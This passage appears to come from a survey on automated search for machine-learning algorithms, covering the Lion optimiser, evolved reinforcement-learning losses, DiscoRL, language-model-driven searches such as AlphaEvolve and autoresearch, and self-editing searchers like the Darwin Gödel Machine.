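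The evolved program still resembles AdamW. AdamW divides the momentum by the square root of an average of squared gradients, while the evolved program divides a number by the square root of its own square, which always gives 1 or −1.

The merged average involved some rounding. Substituting the first `interp` line into the second gives $v \leftarrow 0.003g + 0.997v$. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, it becomes $v \leftarrow 0.01g + 0.99v$, which forgets old gradients about three times as fast. The published optimiser is therefore partly handmade. With $g$ for the gradient, $m$ for the momentum, $w$ for the weight, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of the weight decay, it is:

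$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= \mathrm{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g)\\
m &\leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g\\
w &\leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)
\end{aligned}
$$

Lion is short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". Here is one step of Adam and one of Lion on three weights, with invented numbers. Each weight starts with a momentum of 0.1, and the example leaves out weight decay and Adam's correction for the first few steps. Both optimisers multiply the update by the learning rate and subtract it from the weight.

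| Weight | Average squared gradient (Adam only) | New gradient | Adam's update | Lion's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady gradients | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B, erratic gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| C, erratic gradients | 1 | −2 | −0.11 | −1 |

Adam moves weight A five times as far as weight B because A's gradients are steadier. Lion moves every weight by the same amount, so only the direction varies. Its updates are generally larger, so it needs a smaller learning rate, about a tenth of Adam's in the settings Chen and colleagues list.

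Weight C shows why Lion uses two constants. The surprising gradient reverses this step, but the stored momentum falls only from 0.1 to 0.079. If the next gradient is 0.1, Lion returns to its old direction, while Adam's momentum is still negative, at −0.089. When Chen and colleagues used a single constant for both computing the step and updating the momentum, a small image model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

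### How good is Lion?

Lion stores one number per weight, while Adam stores two. This reduced the number of chips needed to train one image model from 16 to 8.

Lion raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4% on a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The gain shrank to 0.65 points when the training images were heavily altered at random, a standard way to prevent memorising. On an older type of network, the gain was only 0.1 points. With Lion, an image-generating model reached AdamW's final quality in less than half the steps.

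The transformer comparison also favoured Lion by using batches of 4,096 images. A later test by the same team found that this size was best for Lion, while AdamW did best with 256. Large batches are common because they let many chips share the work, so the advantage is real for people who train that way.

Language models gained less from Lion. Chen and colleagues trained three, with up to 7.5 billion weights, and found that Lion made no difference to how well they predicted text, although it slightly improved their results on other tests. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared Lion with Adam and several other optimisers across a range of model sizes, and found that all of them performed about equally well except plain gradient descent. Lion is therefore competitive and saves memory, but it hasn't made Adam obsolete.

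Google uses Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, warns that the abrupt jump between −1 and 1 in Lion's updates can keep some models from converging, and describes a variant that smooths the jump with an arctangent. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search also found sign-based updates, though its best optimiser also kept Adam's average of squared gradients. That search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, which may favour optimisers that react quickly. Researchers had used signs in optimisers since at least 1993, so the Lion search mainly added a way to combine the sign with two rates of averaging.

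### Evolved losses for reinforcement learning

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, looked for a different component, the loss that a reinforcement learning agent minimises. Their agents learn Q-values, which predict how much reward will follow each possible action. A well-known method called DQN trains a network to make these predictions agree from one step to the next:

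$$L_{\text{DQN}} = \Big(Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')\big)\Big)^2$$

The agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in situation $s'$. $Q'$ is an older copy of the network, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network predicted 5, the agent received 1, the best prediction for the next situation is 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the loss is 1.96, so training raises the prediction. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it learns from the difference between predictions made at successive times.

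Co-Reyes and colleagues write each loss as a graph. For DQN, one branch feeds $s$ into the network and picks out the value for $a$. Another feeds $s'$ into the older copy, takes the largest value, multiplies it by $\gamma$ and adds $r$. A final node computes the squared difference between the two results. The graph can have up to 20 nodes, and a mutation replaces one of them with a random operation on random inputs. Each input and output has a type, such as state, action or list, which rules out meaningless steps like adding an action to a number. The types also let the same loss run in any environment with a fixed set of actions.

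A search tested about 20,000 programs on 300 processors over three days, or roughly one processor-hour per program. About 70% of the proposals repeated an earlier program by the end of training. Each new program first had to balance a pole on a cart, and this quick test eliminated 40% of them, so only about 18 of every hundred proposals went on to the harder environments.

Starting from random graphs and using only the pole-balancing task, the search found the DQN loss without the discount. With a simulated spacecraft-landing task added, it found the complete formula. Both searches reached the maximum score on their own tasks, so including the discount could not have raised the first search's score.

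Searches that started from DQN were more productive, and one of them found a loss that the team named DQNReg:

$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = L_{\text{DQN}} + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

The extra term penalises high predictions. This helps because DQN picks the largest of several uncertain predictions, and that one is often too high by chance. Setting the derivative of the new loss to zero puts each prediction 0.05 below its target. The target itself depends on later predictions that are also too low, so the gap can grow to $0.05/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's predictions were indeed well below the true values. The agent can still act well, because it only needs to rank its actions correctly.

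The search that found DQNReg used three small grid worlds, but DQNReg also worked on Atari games, a big step from those tasks because the agent sees pictures. It scored 65,516 on Road Runner, compared with 39,544 for DQN. However, the team reports results for only four Atari games and took the older methods' scores from earlier papers. Researchers were also working on similar penalties at the time, which suggests that the search can find ideas of current interest.

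The graphs could express only methods close to DQN. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) adds nodes for another major family of methods, which adjust the policy directly. Someone had to add them by hand because the search couldn't create new kinds of node.

### Code against weights

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, stores its learning rule in the weights of a neural network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, argue that a network can be much more flexible than a simple equation. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as Q-values. DiscoRL leaves room for such alternatives by giving each agent extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and the search determines what they should predict.

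A second network, the meta-network, defines the loss. It receives the agent's outputs and rewards, and determines how the agent should change its policy and its predictions. At first its weights are random, so its advice is useless. Discovery then repeats three steps:

1. Many agents, each in its own environment, update themselves with the same meta-network.
2. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform.
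3. It calculates how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that performance, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

The last step follows a gradient through the agents' own learning, which a search over code can't do.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored an average of 13.86 on them over the middle half of the results, beating earlier hand-designed rules. The search used these same games, so results on other environments matter more. Oh and colleagues report that Disco57 also worked well on two other sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, without further discovery. Adding both sets to the search produced a stronger rule, Disco103. The team tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, games not used to discover either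 rule, and found that performance rose with the number and variety of environments used for discovery.

Nobody can read DiscoRL's rule the way they can read Lion's three lines, so Oh and colleagues studied its behaviour and found that the free outputs had come to predict events such as large rewards in the near future. People can sometimes express a learned rule as a formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a network that learned how strongly to discourage large changes to a policy. The researchers analysed its behaviour and wrote a formula based on it, which also performed very well on simulated robots. The network was much easier to interpret than a complete learning rule because the researchers had limited it to one function within a known framework.

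Goldie and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a computer could do this translation. They trained networks to serve as parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, then used evolutionary search to find formulas that gave the same outputs. The formulas did not reproduce an optimiser with eight inputs well. With a larger optimiser, the search converged on nearly constant formulas, and some of the translated optimisers crashed in new environments. The team did not try to translate rules with memory. One such rule takes 19 inputs, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables.

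Chen and colleagues had suggested that symbolic rules should generalise better than networks. Goldie and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they only tested formulas that imitated a network, and a formula that copies a poor network will also be poor. The search that found Lion instead scored programs on how well they trained models. Goldie and colleagues left out that kind of search because it needed too much compute for reinforcement learning. Programs with different instructions can't easily run side by side on one graphics chip, as networks of the same shape can. Goldie and colleagues also trained each rule only once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

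Copying a network into another network of the same size was more successful. It sometimes improved results in new environments and needed no further trials there. Goldie and colleagues concluded that networks are practically the only option for rules with many inputs. Code suits components with a few well-understood inputs, and people can check and edit it.

### Could a search find the learning algorithm for general AI?

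Jeff Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes scaling up this kind of search until it produces general AI, which he defines as AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. An "AI-generating algorithm" would search for network architectures and learning algorithms and create the training environments. He cites natural evolution as a precedent because it is a simple process that produced human intelligence. He acknowledges that people might build general AI by hand first, and thinks both approaches are worth pursuing.

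Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects people to write the learning algorithm. He argues that automated search is best for programs that are cheap to run but too complicated to design by hand. An image classifier fits this description, since it runs in milliseconds and has to know what a truck looks like from every angle. Learning algorithms are the reverse, with simple principles and training runs that can take weeks on a large cluster. The searches described so far show how much the cost of a test limits the number of tests:

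| Search | What it looked for | Typical time per program | Programs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | A whole learning algorithm | Under a millisecond on one core | About 10 trillion or more |
| Lion | An optimiser | Up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 | 20,000 to 30,000 fully tested |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | A loss | About an hour on one processor | About 20,000 |

Byrnes thinks an early general AI would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, to build an understanding of the world from nothing. If each test took a month, 20,000 tests in a row would take almost 1,700 years. A thousand machines working in parallel could finish in 20 months, but each would have to be big enough to train an advanced AI.

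Byrnes also argues that so few tests would give the search too little information to design anything new. Comparing two candidates provides at most one bit, so a few dozen comparisons provide at most a few dozen bits. In AutoML-Zero's experiments, about one random program in 10¹² could learn affine regression, a very simple learning problem. Singling out such a program takes about 40 bits, and therefore at least 40 comparisons. Evolution wasted most of its comparisons and needed around 40 million programs. Byrnes expects people with such slow feedback to study each result and work out what to change.

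He also argues that a network can be slow to run after the search is over. A network that has to sort a list may do so by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than ordinary sorting code. Programmers can avoid this only if they know that the task involves sorting. The argument applies to rules stored as weights, such as DiscoRL's, but much less to rules written as code, such as Lion. Training with Lion usually ran 2 to 15% faster than with AdamW or a similar optimiser.

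Byrnes wrote that he knew of no automated search for a new learning algorithm with state-of-the-art results, but that was before Lion and DiscoRL appeared, and it is now out of date. DiscoRL is the clearer counterexample because its update rule began as random weights, though people still designed the agents, the meta-network and the environments. The search that found Lion started from AdamW. Neither search came close to designing a complete learner at the scale of modern AI.

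The estimate of the compute needed depends most on whether every test has to be a full training run. Lion's search avoided this by using small networks. Training every candidate at 10,000 times that size would have raised the compute from 3,000 chip-days to 30 million, or about 80,000 years on one chip. Small tests work when a better algorithm is also better at small scale, as seems to be true of many optimisers. They would miss an algorithm whose advantage appears only after months of learning, which is the kind Byrnes expects general intelligence to need.

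A search can also save money by testing fewer candidates, but this requires a better way of generating them than random mutation. Goldie and colleagues observe that researchers generally test tens of algorithms instead of thousands when a language model writes the candidates.

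## What changed when language models began to write the candidates?

Random mutation changes a program in ways that don't depend on what the program does. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and research, so the programs it writes usually run and its changes often make sense. A search can then get useful results from a few hundred tests, where AutoML-Zero needed trillions. The rest of the search method has changed much less.

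### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

The best-known searches of this kind are Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, describe them as evolutionary search with a language model in place of the usual mutation and crossover. The loop goes like this:

1. The searcher keeps a store of programs, each with its score.
2. It picks one or more good programs and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores and a description of the task.
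3. The language model writes a changed program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program joins the store, and a high score makes it more likely to appear in later prompts.

One of FunSearch's tasks was to pack items into bins as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. A candidate is a short function that scores every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. A standard rule, Best Fit, picks the bin with the least space left. FunSearch gives a language model such functions with their results, and the model writes a variation. FunSearch found a new packing rule this way, as well as new constructions in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve applies this process to larger programs, including some of the code that trains Google's Gemini models.

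If the store kept only the top scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. FunSearch therefore divides the store into islands, populations that develop separately. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, also sorts programs into a grid by features such as complexity and keeps the best program in each cell. A simple program with a middling score can stay in the store because it is compared only with other simple programs.

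FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are fixed searchers, unlike some newer agents that edit their own scaffold.

### A hundred tests a night

Suppose testing a candidate takes five minutes on one GPU, long enough to train a very small language model. The search can then test about 100 candidates in a night of eight or nine hours.

At that speed, five minutes per program, the 10¹² random programs needed to find one that learns affine regression would take about 9.5 million years. Even the 40 million programs that AutoML-Zero's evolution needed would take about 400 years.

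A search that runs a hundred tests a night makes progress only if perhaps one candidate in a hundred is an improvement. No rule for selecting programs can make up for a proposer that succeeds once in a billion tries. The quality of the proposer therefore matters more than anything else in the loop, at least when each test is a real training run.

Another way to reduce the number of official tests is to let the model experiment before it submits a program. In Peng and colleagues' system, a coding agent can run up to ten small experiments between official tests. On bin packing and a factory scheduling problem, it found better programs than an identical agent that couldn't experiment, and it matched that agent's final results with far fewer official tests. Neither task involves a learning algorithm. With learning algorithms, many of the agent's experiments would also be training runs, so the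 saving might be smaller.

### Searching for losses and update rules

DiscoPOP (2024) was an early search for part of a learning algorithm. A language model wrote loss functions for training other language models on human preferences, received the results for each one, and wrote more. The best one blended two familiar losses, the logistic and the exponential.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson went further in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (March 2026) and searched for whole update rules, the code that turns an agent's experience into changes to its policy. They banned the standard ingredients to encourage unusual rules. A candidate couldn't use its own predictions of future reward as training targets, as DQN does, or train one network to act and another to judge the actions, a common design called actor-critic.

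Each candidate trained agents on five tasks, five times per task. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 chips, so a run of ten generations took twelve and a half days. GPT-5.2 wrote the candidate rules in two runs and Claude 4.5 Opus in two others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and those from Claude between 0.37 and 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues also varied how strongly the search favoured combining dissimilar rules, which changed the top score by less than 0.2. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than this setting, though each model had only two runs.

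The best-known of the resulting rules, CG-FPD, learns to predict how the environment will respond to actions. It uses these predictions to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to copy the plans. Here are its results on four tasks, next to two established methods, PPO and SAC (higher is better):

| Task | CG-FPD | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (used in the search) | 2,408 | 1,579 | 4,989 |
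| Swimmer (new) | 247.5 | 95.0 | 87.8 |
| Reacher (new) | −2.67 | −3.15 | −2.05 |
| Walker2d (new) | 1,604 | 3,163 | 4,595 |

The result on Swimmer is impressive, but SAC is far ahead on the two running tasks. The figures also somewhat overstate CG-FPD's performance, because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned its constants after the search and used the best score from each training run. The agents often got worse before the run ended.

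*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) starts from working code for SAC, PPO or DQN and divides it into five parts, such as the loss for the agent's predictions and the method of exploration. The language model first changes one part at a time, with more attempts going to the parts where changes have helped, and later changes several together. The system also adds short notes on what worked to later prompts. RLDiscover is still a fixed searcher, because these notes don't change the searcher's code.

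A full test of one candidate consists of three runs of a million steps and takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. RLDiscover therefore gives every candidate a short run of 50,000 steps, gives the more promising ones two runs of 200,000, and fully tests only five finalists. Testing 230 candidates this way took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing them all in full. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the short runs can eliminate methods that start slowly and do well later, a weakness we would expect from Byrnes's argument.

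RLDiscover improved on its starting code in all 26 combinations of task and method, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. Much of this improvement came from weak starting code, however. When Li and colleagues started from stronger open-source versions of SAC on nine of the tasks, the median gain fell to 2.6%. On HalfCheetah, the search raised the score of their own version from 5,094 to 9,054, but the open-source version scored 11,002 before any search. On four of the nine tasks, the unmodified open-source code beat the program that evolved from the weaker code.

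Even the 2.6% may be too high, because the winner is chosen from the finalists by the same full-test score that is then reported. Luck has a large effect on these scores. On one robot task, the average return rose from 6.8 to 965, but the winning program's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9.

The most common discovery was a robust loss, which appeared in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs and all five of the best PPO programs. A robust loss, such as the Huber loss, limits the gradient from each error so that a few large errors don't dominate training. With a squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is ten times as large for an error of 10 as for an error of 1, but a Huber loss with its limit set at 1 makes the two gradients equal in size.

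Some of the evolved programs change how SAC handles uncertain predictions. SAC trains two networks to predict future reward and uses the lower prediction, because the higher one is often an overestimate. If the networks predict 10 and 14, SAC uses 10. These programs instead use a value between 10 and the average, 12, and shift it gradually during training. The value moves towards the lower prediction on running and walking tasks, and away from it on manipulation and driving tasks. Li and colleagues write that nobody had proposed this schedule for SAC before.

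They also tried four of the winning programs on eight other movement tasks. Three improved on the baseline in six or seven of the tasks, but the fourth did so in only two. Its code contained fixed step numbers that suited the original task, much like the AutoML-Zero program whose learning rate depended on the size of the pictures.

### Autoresearch and the speedruns

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, used a much simpler loop in a project called autoresearch. A coding agent edits a single file containing a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, *autoresearch*, 2026). Each version trains for five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the previous version,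 so the store holds just one program.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days in March 2026 and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a larger, though still fairly small, model, which trained 11% faster. This second result is the most useful, because some of the changes could have looked like improvements by chance or could have helped only the small model.

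Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning and architecture search that companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The agent may not use this freedom much, however. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which autoresearch agents' edits behaved like hyperparameter tuning and performed worse than two standard tuning algorithms.

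In June 2026 the company Recursive improved on the best earlier result for Karpathy's task. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the score fell from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte, and that the company's version reached the old score 1.3 times as fast. Recursive also cut the record for the NanoGPT speedrun from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. The speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The gain was less than 3%, but people had already worked hard to lower the record. Recursive's third result was faster GPU code, which doesn't change how anything learns.

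In an ordinary speedrun, contestants can make any change that saves time. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes a newer version in which they can change only the optimiser and its settings, which makes it much closer to the search that found Lion. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at it by agents running on 18 models, each with eight H200 chips for up to eight days. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. The next best closed 53.6%, and an agent running on GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Some of this difference comes from running time, since the Fable 5 agent ran for more than eight days and the GPT-5.5 agent for about one, but the Fable 5 agent was already well ahead after 24 hours. Prime Intellect has little confidence that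 optimisers developed this way would work at a larger scale.

### Tuning, recombination and new methods

Tuning changes the numbers in a method. Recombination puts known methods together or moves one to a new place. A new method contains something that nobody had described before. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, but most of these finds are fairly easy to place:

| Search | What it found | Kind |
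|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 20 changes to a small model's training code | Apparently mostly tuning |
| DiscoPOP | A blend of two known losses | Recombination |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Planning with a learned model, plus imitation of the plans | Recombination |
| RLDiscover | Robust losses in place of squared error | Recombination |
| RLDiscover | A schedule for combining two predictions | A small new step |

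Nothing in the table is new in the way backpropagation once was. Sygkounas and colleagues call their rules "novel recombinations of existing reinforcement-learning mechanisms". We can't tell from Recursive's scores whether its system found new ideas or tuned existing ones, because both can lower a loss.

Recombination can still be valuable, as Lion shows. Tuning is a different matter, because cheaper tools can do it.

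### How much of the work is tuning?

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines every edit in 121 searches, which used four systems and produced more than 10,000 programs. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and people checked a sample. The tasks were mathematical constructions and programming contests, so the results may not fully apply to learning algorithms.

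Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit. Rarer edits, such as bringing in an outside library, making the code faster or changing its structure, were the most likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage of programs. The model isn't normally shown the deleted code, so it can keep generating the same lines.

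Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical searches and tuned their constants with a standard algorithm, using only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full search. In one case, the search ended at 0.521 after 100 rounds, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning. The language model had contributed useful structure early on, then spent the later rounds tuning constants much less effectively than the standard algorithm.

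AI4AI-Bench, from August 2026, tests learning algorithms directly. Chi and colleagues gave coding agents ten research projects, each with its own kind of training algorithm, and asked them to improve that algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU and can check its ideas with a quick test. The evaluator then keeps only the agent's code, runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scores the resulting model with a final test that the agent couldn't run. On some projects the quick test draws on the same data as the final one, so these tasks aren't strictly held out.

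A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is perfect. Over 290 attempts by six systems, the average was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below the original algorithm. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. The averages look worse than they are, because on most of the projects no algorithm could score 1. For a language model, a score of 1 would mean predicting every word of a text with complete certainty.

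Chi and colleagues could classify what the agents changed in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agents changed only how they ran the training, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version of the model they kept. In the other 122, the agents changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the update rule, the data or the kind of feedback. Those 122 submissions scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first 141.

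This doesn't prove that changing the learning method caused the higher scores, since the stronger systems changed it more often. One project also accounts for part of the gap, and without it the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. The project's original code trained a model on puzzle boards with reinforcement learning, and the model solved 17% of the boards in the final test. Five submissions reached 100% by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many boards, labelled each position with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. This was sensible, but it works only when someone can compute the best move, and then a trained model is hardly necessary.

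Agents also attempted more ambitious changes when they had more computation for reasoning. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The preference for tuning therefore seems to be partly a result of limited reasoning, and it may be weaker in newer models.

### Does the evolution matter?

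These systems surround the language model with elaborate machinery: the islands, the grid and the rules for choosing parents. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) tested how much this machinery adds. The first baseline uses the same prompt repeatedly to ask a language model for programs, runs them all and keeps the best. The second shows the model some of its earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score.

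With a budget of $20 per problem, the first baseline matched or beat the established system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six. In six of ten machine learning competitions, the second baseline also beat a system designed for them. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change, but a large advantage for the complicated system would have shown up.

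The evolutionary machinery may matter more in longer searches. One problem is to find the most equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, while neither baseline got past 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge built into its setup, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better evolution.

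Expert knowledge can greatly improve a search's results. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt was full of hints about the problem, but in only one of three with a bare prompt. On another problem, search had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as the earlier one. In a search for learning algorithms, the equivalent decisions are which parts of the code the model can change and which tasks it trains on, and people made those decisions in all of the searches above.

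### What does "from scratch" mean when the proposer has read the literature?

AutoML-Zero's random mutations didn't favour backpropagation over any other combination of operations, so when backpropagation appeared, the search had found it. Starting from an empty program is much weaker evidence of discovery when a language model writes the candidates, because backpropagation, Adam and the Huber loss appear many times in its training data and it can reproduce any of them. The prior knowledge is now in the model that proposes the candidates rather than in the starting program.

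In RLDiscover, robust losses appeared repeatedly in separate searches, which Li and colleagues treat as evidence that the searches are finding something reusable. The test scores support the idea that these losses help. But the repetition adds little evidence, because a language model wrote the candidates in every search, and a model trained on text about the Huber loss may produce it whenever someone asks for a better loss.

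Where a method came from matters for judging whether such searches can go beyond what people already know, though not for someone who just wants faster training. There are several ways to test whether a search has done so.

Sygkounas and colleagues banned the known solutions from their search. It found rules without the banned parts, but it built them from other known parts, and a ban can cover only the methods someone thinks to list. When they added a reward prediction, one of the banned parts, to the discovered rule CG-FPD, its best scores fell on all three tasks they tried, so the ban doesn't seem to have forced the search into an obviously poor design.

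*When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared agents' methods with human ones. The researchers collected 327 entries from human leaderboards for six tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather. For each task, they split the methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If two methods use the same network and loss but only one averages several models' predictions, the distance is 1.

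About 45% of the agents' methods matched a human method in every module, and another 28% differed in only one. Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% fell inside the "design space" of human methods, but they expanded that space to include any new choice that fitted an existing module, so even a completely new loss function could count as inside. A more useful measure is the share of the agents' individual choices that had already appeared in human methods, which was 95.3%. None of the 23 methods that fell outside the space ranked in the top quarter for its task.

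The agents mostly worked from memory, searching for existing methods in only two of the 60 experiments where they had internet access. But human researchers also spend much of their time recombining known parts, so it is hard to say whether 95% is unusually high without the same figures for new human papers.

Two easier checks would catch many false claims of novelty. The first is to ask the model for a method many times without any search, as Gideoni and colleagues did. If the claimed method appears in the first hundred answers, the search didn't discover it. The second is to tune the starting program with at least as many tests as the search used, as the Lion paper did with AdamW.

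The strictest test would use a language model whose training data ends before the answer was published. Gideoni and colleagues point out that their models' training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models couldn't have memorised those answers. To test this for learning algorithms, researchers could train a language model only on text from before 2014, the year Adam appeared, and see whether a search that uses it to propose programs finds Adam or something as good. Success would show that the search can get at least one step beyond the model's training data. But a model trained on so little text might write code too poorly for the search to work.

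## Does a searcher that rewrites itself find more than a fixed one?

A language model that can write a new optimiser can also rewrite the code that runs the search. Since 2023, several groups have built systems that do this, and a few have compared them with fixed searchers.

The argument for self-editing is that gains could compound, because a better search method also helps find the next improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that systems that discover better update rules might gain more capability from each unit of compute, but also that self-improvement might stall because good feedback and evaluation can't grow fast enough.

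The argument against letting a searcher rewrite itself is that each change takes many ordinary tests to evaluate, because a change can be judged only by what the searcher then finds. Lenat put the number at about ten for EURISKO's rules.

### How long an improvement takes to repay its cost

Let $c$ be the cost of testing one change to the searcher, as a fraction of the cost of an ordinary search. Let $q$ be the share of changes that help, and $s$ the share of a search's cost that a helpful change saves. Finding one helpful change takes $1/q$ tests on average, so the number of later searches needed to repay it is

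$$N = \frac{c}{q\,s}$$

Suppose an ordinary search tests 100 candidates, and a changed searcher needs a trial of ten candidates, which is Lenat's factor. If one change in 14 helps, finding it costs 140 candidate tests. A change that makes searches 10% cheaper saves ten tests each time, so it repays its cost after 14 searches. But a trial of ten candidates may be too short to distinguish a good searcher from a lucky one. If each change needs three complete searches, finding a helpful one costs 4,200 tests:

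| Trial of each changed searcher | Searches to repay a 10% saving | Searches to repay a 50% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates | 14 | About 3 |
| Three complete searches | 420 | 84 |

A fixed searcher could have used those 4,200 tests to run 42 more searches. A fair comparison therefore gives both kinds of searcher the same total number of tests.

By the same arithmetic, gains compound only if the first change also reduces the number of tests needed to find the next one, which means the searcher has to become better at improving searchers. Suppose the first change halves the tests per search from 100 to 50, but finding a second change takes as many tests as finding the first. If the second change halves the tests per search again, it saves only 25, so it takes twice as many searches to make up for the tests spent finding it.

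Many people can copy an improved scaffold once someone has found it, which spreads the work of finding it over many searches. Replacing the real test with one that is easier to run also reduces the work. Most recent systems measure how well a changed agent solves programming problems, rather than how well it searches, and assume that a better programmer will also be better at rewriting itself.

### What the systems may edit

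STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with an improver, a program that prompts a language model to raise another program's score. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. It scores each new improver by the programs that improver produces, which is a direct test but takes a lot of compute. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from one round to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Self-editing can therefore make a searcher worse when a weak model proposes the edits.

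*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or replaces whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

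After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent could view part of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one.

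An agent that programs well may still have descendants that program badly, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify next by the combined results of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 20, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 14 of 20. A scores higher on its own, but B's family has solved 19 of 30 tasks and A's only 14. The machine therefore usually picks B, with some randomness so that it sometimes picks from families that have had few tests.

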